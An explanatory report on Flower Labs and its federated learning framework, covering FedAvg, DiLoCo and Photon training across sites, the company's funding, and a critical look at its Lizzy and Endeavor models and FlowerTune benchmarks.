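# Flower Labs and the decentralized training of AI models

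## What is Flower Labs, and how does federated learning work?

Flower Labs is a startup based in London and Hamburg that develops Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning. Daniel Beutel, Taner Topal and Nicholas Lane founded the company in 2023, having developed Flower since 2020 as a research project at the University of Cambridge. Federated learning trains one shared AI model on data that several parties hold. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own records and passes on the resulting changes to the model, while the records stay where they are. Hospitals and banks are the usual examples of users, because the law or commercial caution often stops them from pooling their data.

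In most AI training, the developer instead gathers the data in one place, usually a data centre full of specialised chips, and trains the model there. If good models can be trained across many separate sites, organisations without a large data centre could combine their machines, and governments would find it harder to oversee AI by monitoring large concentrations of computing power. How realistic this is depends a good deal on the mechanics of training, which are simple enough to work through by hand.

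### One round of federated learning

The models discussed here are neural networks, which are essentially long lists of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers in small steps so that the model makes fewer errors on example data. In February 2016, McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term "federated learning" and an algorithm for it, federated averaging (FedAvg), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They were thinking of phones, which hold private messages and photos, and called each participating device a client, but a client can also be a hospital or a computing cluster.

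A central server holds the shared model and repeats the following round, often hundreds of times:

1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends each of them the current model.
2. Each chosen client splits its data into small batches. For every batch it computes the gradient, which shows how the error would change with each parameter, and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the error. It may go through its whole dataset several times.
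3. Each client sends back its adjusted parameters and the number of records it trained on.
4. The server takes a weighted average of the returned parameters. That average is the shared model for the next round.

The weights are each client's share of the data. If m clients took part, the server computes

w = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + … + (nₘ/n)·wₘ

where w₁ is the value the first client returned, n₁ is the number of records that client holds, and n is the total across all m clients. The server does this separately for every parameter. Suppose one client has 100 records and returns 2.0 for some parameter, while another has 300 records and returns 4.0. Their shares are a quarter and three quarters, so the new value is 0.25 × 2.0 + 0.75 × 4.0 = 3.5. A plain average would give 3.0, and each record at the small client would then count three times as much as a record at the large one.

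A better reason for the weighting than fairness between records is that it makes the average equal to one step of ordinary training on the pooled data if every client takes a single step using all its data. McMahan and colleagues used this single-step version as their baseline. Every step requires an exchange over the network, though, and they expected phones to upload at 1 megabyte per second or less and to take part only while charging and on free wi-fi. FedAvg therefore has the clients take many steps between exchanges. With batches of ten records and five passes through the data, the small client in the example would take 50 steps per round and the large one 150. The Google team found that these local steps cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

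At that point, the result no longer exactly matches pooled training, and the average of two separately trained networks is not guaranteed to work well. The team tested this with pairs of models that recognise handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. When the two models started from different random parameters, their average performed badly. When they started from the same parameters, the average had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either model alone. This is why every round begins by sending the same model to all chosen clients.

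Those 600-image sets were random draws from one collection, though, which makes them easier to train on than real-world data. One person's typing differs from the population's, and a children's hospital sees different patients from a cardiac clinic. Researchers call such data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). The more the clients' data differ, the further their models can drift apart between averages, and much of the later research modifies FedAvg to handle this.

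### What Flower set out to fix

The algorithm takes up about a dozen lines, but running it on thousands of different devices that drop out without warning is much harder, and around 2020 few academics had tried. *Flower* (Beutel, Topal and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 150 papers on federated learning from the preceding two years and found that the large majority used at most 100 clients. Even the bigger studies simulated their clients on ordinary computers. Companies reported systems with thousands or even millions of clients, but those systems were closed. The open-source tools could simulate an algorithm but could not run it on a phone, so researchers had no easy way to learn whether a method would work on real devices. Flower was meant to let them move the same experiment from simulation to real devices, whatever programming language or machine-learning library each device used.

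The work came mainly out of Cambridge, where all three founders worked or studied. Javier Fernandez-Marques, who co-wrote the paper, was in Oxford's computer science department and later moved to Flower Labs. According to the founders' biographies at Y Combinator, the American startup accelerator that later backed the company, Beutel has a master's degree from Oxford and Lane once taught there.

Memory is the first obstacle to simulating many clients, since a million copies of even a modest model would fill most machines. Flower's Virtual Client Engine creates only a lightweight placeholder for each client. When the server selects a client, the engine loads that client's model and data if the hardware has room, and otherwise queues the client.

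In the revised text of their paper, Beutel and colleagues used this engine on 51 million Amazon book reviews by 15 million users, treating each user as a client. They fine-tuned (further trained) an existing language model, DistilBERT, to predict a review's star rating from its text. The whole simulation ran on two NVIDIA V100 graphics processors and a 22-core processor. Training did not converge with 10 or 50 clients per round. Raising the number to 500 made the model learn faster, but it learned more slowly again at 1,000, which the team attributed to the large differences between users' data.

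The server drew from a pool of 15 million clients, but no more than 1,000 trained in any round. All the clients were slices of one dataset on one machine. The experiment was meant to show that researchers can study very large populations with little hardware, and it did. It provides little evidence about coordinating 15 million phones.

Flower is not always the fastest simulator. On a handwriting task with three clients per round and one local pass through the data, it took 59 minutes, about the same as Google's TensorFlow Federated, while a rival called FedJax took just over five. Flower was faster than FedJax when each client had a lot of work to do, finishing in about 80 minutes with 100 local passes, compared with FedJax's 173.

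Smaller tests under more realistic conditions showed more clearly what slows federated learning down. The team set up 40 clients in the cloud and throttled their connections to match mobile speeds in 40 countries. Training took 8.9 minutes when every client had Canadian speeds and 108 minutes when every client had Iraqi speeds. Slow processors also delayed training, but by less. On small NVIDIA boards, it took 80 minutes with graphics processors and 102 without. Making the slower boards submit unfinished work on the faster ones' schedule removed the delay but lowered accuracy from 67% to 63%. On Android phones, Flower itself added less than a tenth of a second per round.

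In the longest run, which lasted about 15 days, fifty clients trained an image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million pictures. The classifier reached 59.1% accuracy, compared with 63% for training in one place. The team had divided the pictures evenly among the clients, so non-IID data did not cause the gap. They thought longer training would have narrowed it.

### How a Flower system works today

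A deployed Flower system has a central server and multiple clients. According to Flower Labs' *Flower Architecture*, the server and each client have a long-running program that handles communication and a short-lived program that contains the code for one project. On the server, these are the SuperLink and the ServerApp; on a client, they are the SuperNode and the ClientApp. Developers write the two apps, and Flower supplies the rest, including the SuperExec, a process that starts and stops the apps.

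In a typical round, the ServerApp chooses the clients and sends their instructions to the SuperLink. The SuperNodes contact the SuperLink to request tasks. A SuperNode that receives one launches its ClientApp, which trains on the local data, and then returns the result through the SuperLink. The ServerApp averages the results. Flower Labs specifies that SuperNodes make only outgoing connections, so a hospital can take part without opening its network to incoming ones. The company advises encrypting the connection between SuperNodes and the SuperLink in all real deployments.

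The apps can be very short. *Supercharging Federated Learning with Flower and NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a sample project whose ClientApp is about 20 lines of Python. It loads the parameters it has received, trains for one pass, and returns the new parameters and the number of training examples, which is all that the FedAvg formula requires. The ServerApp is even shorter and only specifies the number of rounds and a strategy.

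In Flower, a strategy is the set of server-side rules that determine which clients train, what settings they get and how the server combines their results. FedAvg is one strategy. Others are designed to handle clients that disconnect or fall behind (a fault-tolerant FedAvg), differences in devices and networks (FedProx) or uneven performance across clients (QFedAvg). FedAdam and its relatives replace FedAvg's plain averaging with a more elaborate update on the server. A researcher can often switch between strategies without changing the client code, which helps explain Flower's appeal for comparing methods. FedProx is an exception because the client code must add a penalty during local training to keep each client's model close to the shared one.

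Several projects can share one installation. For example, two research groups could run different models over the same SuperLink and SuperNodes, with all the hospitals in a network joining the first project and only two joining the second. Flower also has a Simulation Runtime, separate from this Deployment Runtime, for experiments without real clients.

### Rival frameworks, and Flower inside FLARE

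Flower's competitors were built for different purposes. Google built TensorFlow Federated to experiment with federated algorithms, and it depends closely on Google's TensorFlow library. PySyft, from the non-profit OpenMined, is designed for private computation more broadly. *Towards Adapting Federated & Quantum Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, a 2025 survey, describes how PySyft adds remote execution and encryption to the data structures of common machine-learning libraries. When Beutel and colleagues compared PySyft with Flower, PySyft's data holders acted as servers and waited to be contacted, while Flower's contacted the server themselves. They thought PySyft's approach limited its scale.

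FATE comes from the Chinese online bank WeBank and is meant for industry. *Federated Learning* (2022), an earlier survey, lists its three modes. In the horizontal mode, the parties hold the same sort of record about different people, as in the FedAvg example above. In the vertical mode, they hold different information about the same people, as a bank and a retailer with common customers might. The transfer mode helps when there is little overlap. NVIDIA FLARE is also for organisations rather than phones. *NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a toolkit for collaboration between enterprises, with support for homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data.

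There is little evidence about which of these frameworks are still maintained. The network-intrusion survey and *Modular Federated Learning*, both from 2025, between them still list all of the frameworks, but being listed doesn't prove that anyone maintains the code. Flower's own documentation had reached version 1.34 by August 2026. *Where is the Testbed for my Federated Learning Research?* (2024) describes a test facility that uses Flower, and judges Flower the most popular federated learning framework at the time. The facility was designed so that Flower could be replaced, so its builders had no need to exaggerate Flower's popularity.

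Flower Labs chose to cooperate with NVIDIA, the maker of FLARE. NVIDIA had focused on running federated projects reliably inside companies, while Flower had more algorithms and the researchers who write them. The joint paper by Roth and colleagues shows how a Flower app runs inside FLARE without changes to its code. Flower's SuperNode normally sends messages to the SuperLink over gRPC, a common protocol for calls between programs. In the combined system, the SuperNode changes only the address it calls, sending messages to a small local server inside the FLARE client on the same site. The FLARE client forwards each message to the FLARE server, which passes it to the SuperLink, and the reply returns the same way.

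Routing Flower's messages through FLARE gives Flower projects access to FLARE's features. FLARE resends failed messages and aborts the job if they don't get through within a time limit. It also handles certificates and user permissions, and can run several jobs without opening extra network ports. To check that the routing didn't affect training, the team ran the same small project natively and inside FLARE, using the same random seeds, and got identical training curves. This is good evidence that FLARE passes messages on intact, but the experiment didn't test a large deployment with failing connections, where FLARE is supposed to help. In July 2024, the two companies planned to include the integration in a forthcoming FLARE release.

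### Reproducibility and the developer community

Results in federated learning are hard to compare because they depend on both the algorithm and how the experimenter divides the data among clients. For the algorithms, Flower Baselines provides a public collection of published methods that contributors have re-implemented in Flower. Many date from the Summer of Reproducibility in 2023, for which the company offered up to $100,000 to contributors. One contributor, Lindskog-Munzing, supplied a version of FedPer, a method for personalising models, and later joined the company (*Federated AI with Flower*, 2025). For the data, a companion library called Flower Datasets splits public datasets among simulated clients by stated rules, so that another team can recreate the same division. The testbed researchers called the baselines high quality and cited them as one reason for building on Flower.

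Flower Labs has also made two short courses with the online education company DeepLearning.AI, one introducing federated learning and the other on fine-tuning language models with private data. Its annual Flower AI Summit brings developers and researchers together, and the first FLARE prototype was demonstrated publicly at the 2024 summit in London.

### The company and its money

Kahn (2024), in *AI startup Flower Labs, whose software allows AI models to be trained*, dates the company to March 2023, when the founders saw large businesses and government agencies taking up the framework. The business began slightly earlier, as Beutel and Topal had already listed a Hamburg firm called Adap as an affiliation on the Flower paper, and the business database Craft's *Flower Labs* records Adap as the company's former name. Lane kept his professorship at Cambridge, where he leads the Machine Learning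 Systems Lab (CaMLSys). The lab has worked with the company on Photon, a system for training language models across separate sites.

Flower Labs went through Y Combinator's winter 2023 programme and then raised $3.6 million in a first round led by First Spark Ventures. In February 2024 it raised another $20 million in a Series A, a startup's first large funding round, at a valuation of $100 million. The venture capital firm Felicis led the round and put in $15 million, according to Detweiler and Pezeshki in *Why Federated AI Will Be Everywhere, Soon*. Beutel, Topal and Lane, in *Flower Labs raises $20M Series A*, also list Mozilla Ventures and the chief executive of Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models, among the backers. At the time the company had 13 employees and knew of more than 1,100 projects that used its software.

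The two rounds add up to $23.6 million, which matches Craft's total. Tech.eu's *Cambridge University spinout launches AI model "competitive" with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) gives the total as "over £23m", or roughly $30 million. There is no sign of a later round that would explain the difference. Tech.eu's funding database entry, *Flower Labs*, listed nothing after February 2024 when it was checked in June 2026, but it also omits the 2023 round, so it may be missing a later one too. Most likely, Tech.eu wrote a pound sign instead of a dollar sign. On either figure, Flower Labs has raised very little for a company that now compares its models with those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

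Flower Labs was in no hurry to earn money either. In early 2024 Beutel told Kahn that the company wanted to win developers first and add paid tools on top of the free framework later. Lane told Keall much the same in *Kiwi's AI start-up Flower Labs, offering a new way of AI training*, and mentioned charging businesses for managed services. SuperGrid, which Flower Labs released as a preview in September 2025, fits that description. In *Announcing Flower SuperGrid*, Ng compares SuperGrid's relation to Flower with GitHub's relation to Git. Customers open an account, connect their SuperNodes and launch an app, and the company runs the federation for them.

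In 2026 Flower Labs began to offer its own models. In April it released Lizzy 7B, an open-weight language model (one whose parameters anyone can download). In September it released Endeavor 1.0, a much more ambitious general model that it licenses to selected organisations.

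## How does Flower Labs train language models across separate sites, and which of its models were made that way?

Developers normally train a large language model on many processors. Each group of processors holds a copy of the model and works on a different slice of every batch of text. At each step, the groups compute their gradients, average them over the network and make the same update to their copies. A gradient contains one number per parameter, so every exchange is about as large as the model, and the next step can't begin until the exchange is finished.

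A model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits (two bytes) each takes up 14 gigabytes, or 112 gigabits. A 1 Gbit/s connection takes 112 seconds to send this much one way. When *Photon* (Sani, Iacob and colleagues, 2024) trained a model of this size in the ordinary way, each step took about eight seconds of computation, so over a 1 Gbit/s link the processors would have spent more than 90% of the time waiting. Links inside a data centre run at 100 to 400 Gbit/s, which cuts the transfer to roughly a second or less.

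Over 64,000 steps, an exchange at every step would take 83 days of sending in one direction. Exchanging every 500 steps reduces the number of exchanges to 128 and the total time to four hours. FedAvg already works this way, but it was unclear whether a language model would still learn well if its copies trained separately for hundreds of steps at a time.

### DiLoCo

In November 2023, Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported encouraging results in *DiLoCo* (Distributed Low-Communication), which adapted FedAvg to language models. They assumed a handful of "workers", each a cluster of well-connected processors, with only slow links between the clusters.

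In each round, every worker receives the shared parameters θ and takes 500 steps on its own data. It uses AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. The worker then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. With k workers, the average change is

Δ = (1/k)·[(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θₖ)]

An outer optimiser then applies this change to the shared model. If it simply subtracted Δ from θ, the result would be the plain average of the workers' models, as in FedAvg with equal weights. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running total v of the changes from earlier rounds:

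v ← μ·v + Δ

θ ← θ − η·(Δ + μ·v)

Here μ sets how much of the earlier rounds' updates to carry over, and η sets the step size. Updates to a parameter grow when several rounds push it in the same direction and partly cancel when they push it in opposite directions. Douillard and colleagues found that plain averaging performed poorly when used instead of this outer step.

The researchers measured quality by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 15 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely options, so lower is better. In their main test, they took a model with 150 million parameters that had already had 24,000 steps of ordinary training and trained it for another 64,000 steps with eight workers, reaching a perplexity of 15.02. Ordinary training with a batch eight times larger, which uses the same amount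 of data and computation, reached 15.30 and required an exchange at every step. Using the same computation for eight times as many steps gave a better result, 14.72, but took eight times as long.

The method also worked with long gaps between exchanges. Perplexity was only 2.9% higher with an exchange every 1,000 steps than with one every 50. The similarity of the workers' texts also made little difference. The main test deliberately gave each worker a different kind of text, and splitting the text randomly among eight workers instead gave a perplexity of 15.08.

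The largest model in these experiments had just 400 million parameters. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) later addressed the question of model size, and *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes a method that lets workers keep computing while they exchange updates.

### From FlowerLLM to Photon

In March 2024, Flower Labs and Lane's Cambridge lab announced FlowerLLM, their first language model trained from scratch by federated learning. It had 1.3 billion parameters, more than three times as many as DeepMind's largest such model, and was trained on 16 graphics processors (GPUs). In *Introducing FlowerLLM*, Lane, Sani and Iacob promised to release the code, weights and settings. They expected to reach at least 30 billion parameters within the year, but the largest model they reported in 2024 had 7 billion.

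Flower Labs trains these models with Photon, a system that runs on top of Flower. *The Future of Large Language Model Pre-training is Federated* (Sani, Iacob and colleagues, May 2024) first described the system and reported training models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on servers in different countries. Sani and colleagues presented the fuller *Photon* paper, with models of up to 7 billion parameters, at the MLSys conference in 2025.

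Photon has a central server called the aggregator, clients that train the model, and data sources that stream text to the clients. The data source and the client don't have to belong to the same organisation. A publisher with a large archive and no GPUs could pair up with a computing provider, although it would have to trust that provider with its text. A round works as follows:

1. The aggregator chooses the clients and sends them the current model.
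2. Each client opens its data stream and checks its hardware. If fast links connect its GPUs, they exchange gradients at every step, as in a data centre. If the links are slow, the client divides its data among its machines and runs a small federation of its own.
3. The client trains for a fixed number of steps (500 in the billion-parameter runs), saves a checkpoint and returns its parameters. It can compress them first, or add random noise for privacy.
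4. The aggregator averages the changes, updates the shared model and saves it.

For that last update, the 2025 paper uses plain FedAvg by default, which had worked badly for DeepMind. The May 2024 preprint used momentum on the server instead. It also mixed three types of NVIDIA GPU (A40, A100 and H100), whereas the later experiments assume that all clients have the same hardware. The evidence that Photon can handle mixed hardware therefore comes from the smaller models.

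Sani and colleagues attribute much of Photon's efficiency to combining small client batches with high learning rates, which set how far each step moves the parameters. A small batch gives a noisy gradient, so developers usually have to lower the learning rate to keep training stable. Photon averages across clients, which reduces some of the noise and lets each client keep taking large steps. For the 125-million-parameter model, each client used batches of 32 text sequences, compared with 256 in centralized training, and the learning rate fell over 40,960 steps instead of 5,120. When the team tried small batches in centralized training, the model diverged unless they cut the learning rate in proportion.

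This recipe applies to the small model, but in the published settings for the models with 1.3 billion parameters or more, each client's batch is as large as the whole centralized batch.

### How well Photon works

The team trained its 7-billion-parameter model on 32 H100 GPUs, eight each in Utah, Texas, Quebec and Maharashtra, with the aggregator in England. The 3-billion model used 16 GPUs at the same four sites, and the 1.3-billion model used 22 across all five. The text came from C4, a public collection of web pages, which the team split at random.

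| Model size | Perplexity: Photon | Perplexity: centralized | Hours: Photon | Hours: centralized over 10 Gbit/s | Centralized hours without communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 20.1 | 23.2 | 18.0 | 26.7 | 6.5 |
| 3 billion | 15.7 | 18.2 | 25.2 | 56.6 | 16.1 |
| 7 billion | 13.8 | 16.6 | 95.6 | 147.9 | 50.7 |

The hours are the time each method needs to reach the same perplexity. They come from a formula that combines measured computing speeds with an assumed 10 Gbit/s link, which centralized training must also use. Under that assumption, Photon finishes the 7-billion-parameter model 35% sooner, because its exchanges take six minutes in total, compared with 97 hours for centralized training.

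A real data centre would have much faster links. At 400 Gbit/s, the same formula puts ordinary training at about 53 hours, well ahead of Photon, which needs nearly twice as much computation for the 7-billion-parameter model and 2.8 times as much for the smallest of the three. Photon's advantage is on slow connections. The slowest link in the team's ring of sites, between Maharashtra and Quebec, ran at 0.8 Gbit/s. At that speed, ordinary training would spend about 50 days communicating, and Photon a little over an hour.

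The ring is the most efficient arrangement, but the sites must send updates directly to each other, and it fails if one site drops out. Sending all updates through the aggregator avoids both problems but puts more traffic through one connection.

The perplexity results are harder to interpret. Sani and colleagues report that Photon's models did better than centrally trained ones "given the same computational resources", with 16.9% lower perplexity at 7 billion parameters. But four clients with full-sized batches process four times as much text per step as the centralized run, so if both runs took the same number of steps, the federated model was trained on more text. "The same computational resources" may mean only that both methods had the same number of GPUs. The experiment shows that federated training can produce a working 7-billion-parameter model, but it is weaker evidence that it produces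 a better one for the same computation.

The team compared Photon with DiLoCo only on the 125-million-parameter model. With four clients, Photon reached a perplexity of 35 in 2.6 hours, while DiLoCo took 5.3 hours. The team ran DiLoCo with an outer learning rate of 0.1, the lowest of the four values it tried, because training broke down at the higher ones before reaching that perplexity. DeepMind's experiments used larger batches and far more text per parameter, so Photon might not be twice as fast under the conditions DiLoCo was designed for.

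In a separate test of Photon on the small model, training still converged when one or four of eight clients dropped out in every round, although it needed more rounds to process the same amount of text. It failed only when seven dropped out. The team also gave clients different kinds of writing, such as academic papers, Wikipedia and novels. When every client took part, training behaved much as it did with randomly split data, but it became more erratic when only some did.

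Since publication, the team has corrected its figures for how much of the GPUs' theoretical speed it used. One of the original figures was above 100% because the software had compared H100s with the peak speed of the older A100. The corrected figures for the 7-billion-parameter model are 7% with Photon and 10.5% with centralized training. The perplexities and training times did not change.

The 7-billion-parameter model was not very capable. It scored 26.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores 25%. The team had chosen the model's training text to compare methods, and expected a better mix of text to improve the model.

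In *Photon*, a company post with the same title as the paper, Sani, Iacob and Lane (2025) described training a 13-billion-parameter model on a richer mix of web text, code and mathematics. The clients now also averaged the internal state of their optimisers, which increased the traffic per exchange. Over links of about 3 Gbit/s, Photon processed text more than twice as fast as ordinary training. They reported only the first 16 rounds and promised the full recipe and test results as training progressed. There is no sign that the finished model was released.

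*DEPT* (2024), a related project by Iacob, Sani and colleagues, deals with sites whose texts differ so much that they need different vocabularies. A language model starts by looking up each token (a word or part of one) in an embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. *DEPT* separates this table from the rest of the network, so that sites can train the rest together without sharing the whole table. In one test across 17 collections of text, a variant that gives each site only the rows it needs reached an average perplexity of 31.1, roughly matching the 31.2 and 31.9 of two versions of standard training. Smaller tables also reduce traffic, but this matters less as models grow, since the table makes up almost a third of Photon's 125-million-parameter model and only about 3% of the 7-billion one.

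### Which models were trained across sites?

Flower Labs has documented training across sites for its research models. The evidence is much thinner for the models it has promoted since.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Evidence of training across sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowerLLM | March 2024 | 1.3 billion | Research preprint describing servers in different countries |
| Photon models | late 2024 | up to 7 billion | Conference paper with sites, GPUs and link speeds |
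| Collective-1 | March 2025 | 7 billion | Announcement of the project |
| Photon 13B | May 2025 | 13 billion | Early results from an unfinished run |
| Lizzy 7B | April 2026 | about 7 billion | None |
| Endeavor 1.0 and 1.1 | from September 2026 | not stated | None |

Collective-1 was a joint project with Vana, a network where people pool their personal data and share in the proceeds. Vana announced it as the first "user-owned" foundation model, a general model that others can adapt to many tasks. Vana's members had contributed chat and social media messages, and health, sleep, location and car data. Flower Labs was to supply the training technology. Lane predicted that the model would outperform existing ones in several important areas. After the first version, with 7 billion parameters, the plan was to build one with 30 billion and then 100 billion.

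There is no sign that the weights, a technical report or either of the larger models ever appeared. Flower Labs now calls Endeavor the second model in its programme, after Lizzy, so its count excludes Collective-1. The partners may have produced a model and kept it private. Without weights or test results, outsiders cannot tell how good it was or how much the members' data contributed.

### Lizzy 7B

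Lizzy is easier to examine because it is open-weight and has a permissive licence. Flower Labs built it in the UK for British users and compares it with two European models of similar size, EuroLLM 9B and Apertus 8B. Lizzy scores 67.9% on MMLU, ahead of Apertus at 63.4% and EuroLLM at 57.4%. The gap is much wider on MATH, a set of competition problems, where Lizzy scores 77.9% and the others score 31.3% and 22.4%.

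Although Lizzy was made for the UK, it comes last on multiple-choice recall in Flower Labs' own tests of British knowledge, scoring 71.0% against 77.6% for EuroLLM and 80.8% for Apertus. It leads on the questions that require reasoning. The launch post also calls Lizzy competitive with the 8B model from the French company Mistral, but gives no scores for that model.

Flower Labs' *Lizzy Training and Evaluation* describes four stages of training: pre-training on public text, code and mathematics; fine-tuning on example conversations; fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers; and reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a program can check. The last stage suits mathematics particularly well and may explain part of the model's lead in that subject. The paper does not mention sites, clients or rounds, and Flower Labs has not released the full mix of training data.

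Flower Labs comes closest to linking Lizzy with decentralized training in its launch post, *Lizzy-7B*, where it writes that the model "leverages knowledge from a multi-year R&D effort" into distributed systems. That knowledge could also help a model trained in a single data centre, so the statement doesn't establish that Lizzy was trained across separate sites.

In the same post, Flower Labs thanks several groups for "foundational contributions on which we have built", among them the Olmo team at the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that publishes open models. Flower Labs doesn't specify whether it used Olmo's design, code, data or trained weights. The configuration of its *Lizzy 7B*, which lists 32 layers, 32 attention heads, a hidden size of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, can't settle this either. Even a perfect match with Olmo 3 7B would show only a common design,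 which a developer can copy and train from random parameters. Evidence of shared weights would have to come from comparing the models' parameters or from Flower Labs' training records.

### Endeavor

According to Flower Labs' *Endeavor*, the Endeavor model builds on other developers' "leading open-weight models", which the company does not name. Flower Labs continued their pre-training, trained them further for particular skills and carried over knowledge of Britain from Lizzy. The scores below are percentages.

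| Test | Endeavor 1.1 | Endeavor 1.0 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 94.4 | 92.0 | 94.1 | 92.6 |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 99.9 | 98.2 | 95.1 | 97.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 94.5 | 94.1 | 95.9 | 91.7 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 81.1 | – | 83.0 | 81.2 |

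These scores put Endeavor level with strong models from much richer companies, although the tests do little to distinguish the models, and all four have the same score on AIME. Flower Labs advises treating the comparison as only indicative, because other organisations measured the rivals' scores using different test set-ups.

Outsiders also can't tell how much of the performance Flower Labs added. They would need the original open-weight models' scores on the same tests, and the company hasn't named those models. They can't inspect the weights of Flower Labs' own models either, because the company distributes them privately to approved customers.

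In the launch post, Flower Labs mentions years of work on distributed systems but does not claim to have trained Endeavor across sites. The one distributed process it describes is FlowerBench, a set of workplace tasks contributed by participating organisations. The tasks run on those organisations' own computers, so their data stays in place during testing. Only cleaned-up results go back to Flower Labs, which uses them to guide further training. Endeavor could still have been trained entirely in one data centre.

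## Does leaving private data in place protect it and produce better models?

Flower Labs' founders argue that AI developers are running short of good public data, while most of the world's data is private and scattered. Lane (2024) predicted in a London workshop talk, *The Future of Large Language Models (and AI) is Federated*, that developers would soon train every leading model with federated learning. In The Innovator's *Startup Of The Week*, Beutel estimates that there are about 2,000 trillion tokens of non-public data. Even one percent of that would be 20 trillion tokens, but much of the private data is presumably repetitive or routine, and its owners would have to agree to its use.

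The founders also expect this kind of training to make AI less concentrated in a few firms. Beutel told The Innovator that a country with a weak AI industry could link its organisations' data into one large virtual dataset under its own control. He also hopes to train very large models on people's phones. He told Kahn that a cluster of 22,000 NVIDIA H100 chips offers about 2.9 exaflops (billions of billions of operations per second), while all the Samsung phones with a Snapdragon 8 processor offer 69.9. This comparison favours the phones because it assumes about 130 teraflops per H100, less than a seventh of the chip's peak speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. The largest models also don't fit on a phone.

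The claim that leaving private data in place protects it is separate from the claim that doing so produces better models. A model could learn a lot from hospital records and still leak them, or it could learn very little without leaking anything.

### Does private data produce better models?

Academic studies often find that a federated model performs slightly worse than one trained centrally. Beutel countered in his interview with Kahn that such studies give both methods the same amount of data. In practice, he said, federated learning gives access to far more data, and the resulting model almost always performs better.

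The extra data could plausibly produce better models if it is relevant and clean, but cleaning it is harder when nobody can see all of it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, makes this point in *TechDispatch Federated Learning* (2025), a short report written with Spain's data protection agency. Developers can't compare records across sites and may struggle to judge whether a source is credible.

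Researchers could test Beutel's claim directly by training a model across several hospitals and comparing it with the best model each hospital could train alone. FlowerTune, the company's benchmark for federated fine-tuning, makes a different comparison. It began as a public competition. *Announcing FlowerTune LLM Leaderboard* (Gao, 2024) limited entries to models of up to 13 billion parameters and 200 gigabytes of network traffic. In *FlowerTune*, Gao, Scamarcia and colleagues (2025) then fine-tuned 26 models under uniform conditions in four subject areas.

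| Area | Training examples | Simulated clients | Best of the 26 models | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language | 52,000 | 20 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 64.5% |
| Finance | 76,800 | 50 | Gemma2-9B-Instruct | 84.2% |
| Medicine | 34,000 | 20 | Gemma2-9B-Instruct | 62.3% |
| Coding | 20,000 | 10 | Gemma2-9B-Instruct | 53.3% |

All the training data is public, so no hospital or bank contributed private records. The medical set, for example, consists of question-and-answer flashcards. The team divided each dataset into shards of roughly equal size to imitate separate institutions.

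To reduce traffic, clients train and exchange a small set of parameters rather than the whole model, using LoRA (low-rank adaptation) or its variant DoRA. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. At the rank of 32 used in FlowerTune, B and A together contain about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. DoRA also adjusts the size of the weights separately from their direction. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on the medical data with DoRA took 12 gigabytes of traffic in total. Sending the full model back and forth would have taken about 1,700 gigabytes.

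Averaging these small matrices introduces its own error. If one client returns B = 1 and A = 1 and another returns B = 3 and A = 3, the products are 1 and 9, which average to 5. Averaging B and A separately and then multiplying gives 2 × 2 = 4. The FlexLoRA method averages the products instead. It had the lowest average score of the four aggregation methods in every subject area, so this error was probably not what limited the models' performance.

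The training was brief. In each of the 15 rounds, a fifth of the clients each trained for at most ten steps on batches of 16 examples. For medicine, that is at most 9,600 of the 34,000 examples.

Gao and colleagues give no scores for the same models before fine-tuning, or after fine-tuning on the pooled data, so we can't tell how much fine-tuning improved the scores or how much splitting the data lowered them. Some scores are also too low to be measures of knowledge. The basic version of Llama 3.1 8B got 0.33% on the general-language test, where random guessing would get about 25%, while the version already trained to follow instructions got 57.5%. The basic version could probably answer many of the questions but didn't give its answers in the form the scoring program expected.

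Flower Labs' public *Medical LLM Leaderboard* has a baseline, but it also appears to be a federated model, since its entry lists 40.7 gigabytes of communication. In June 2026, the baseline scored 32.8% and the best entry 63.6%. The entries in second to fifth place all started from Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, which its developers had already fine-tuned on medical data, so much of their lead may predate the federated stage. In the paper's own tests, the choice of starting model also mattered far more than the averaging method. Scores on the medical questions ranged from 22.7% to 25.0% across the four averaging methods with one model, and from 10.8% to 62.3% across the instruction-trained models.

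An entry that once led the medical table came from AI4EOSC, a European research computing project. Its team simulated all the clients on a single graphics processor, using a public dataset. The entry is a fair test of an averaging algorithm, but it doesn't show what hospitals would gain by working together.

There is less evidence from real institutions than the list of users suggests. The Innovator names JPMorgan, Britain's National Health Service and Banking Circle, a European bank that serves payment companies. Banking Circle has to store its European and American data locally. Beutel says Flower helps the bank train better models for detecting money laundering, but the article gives no measurements. The medical case is strongest where no single hospital has enough patients. The EDPS cites work on brain tumours, in which the disease and the preparation of tissue samples varied so much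 that no single location had enough data for training.

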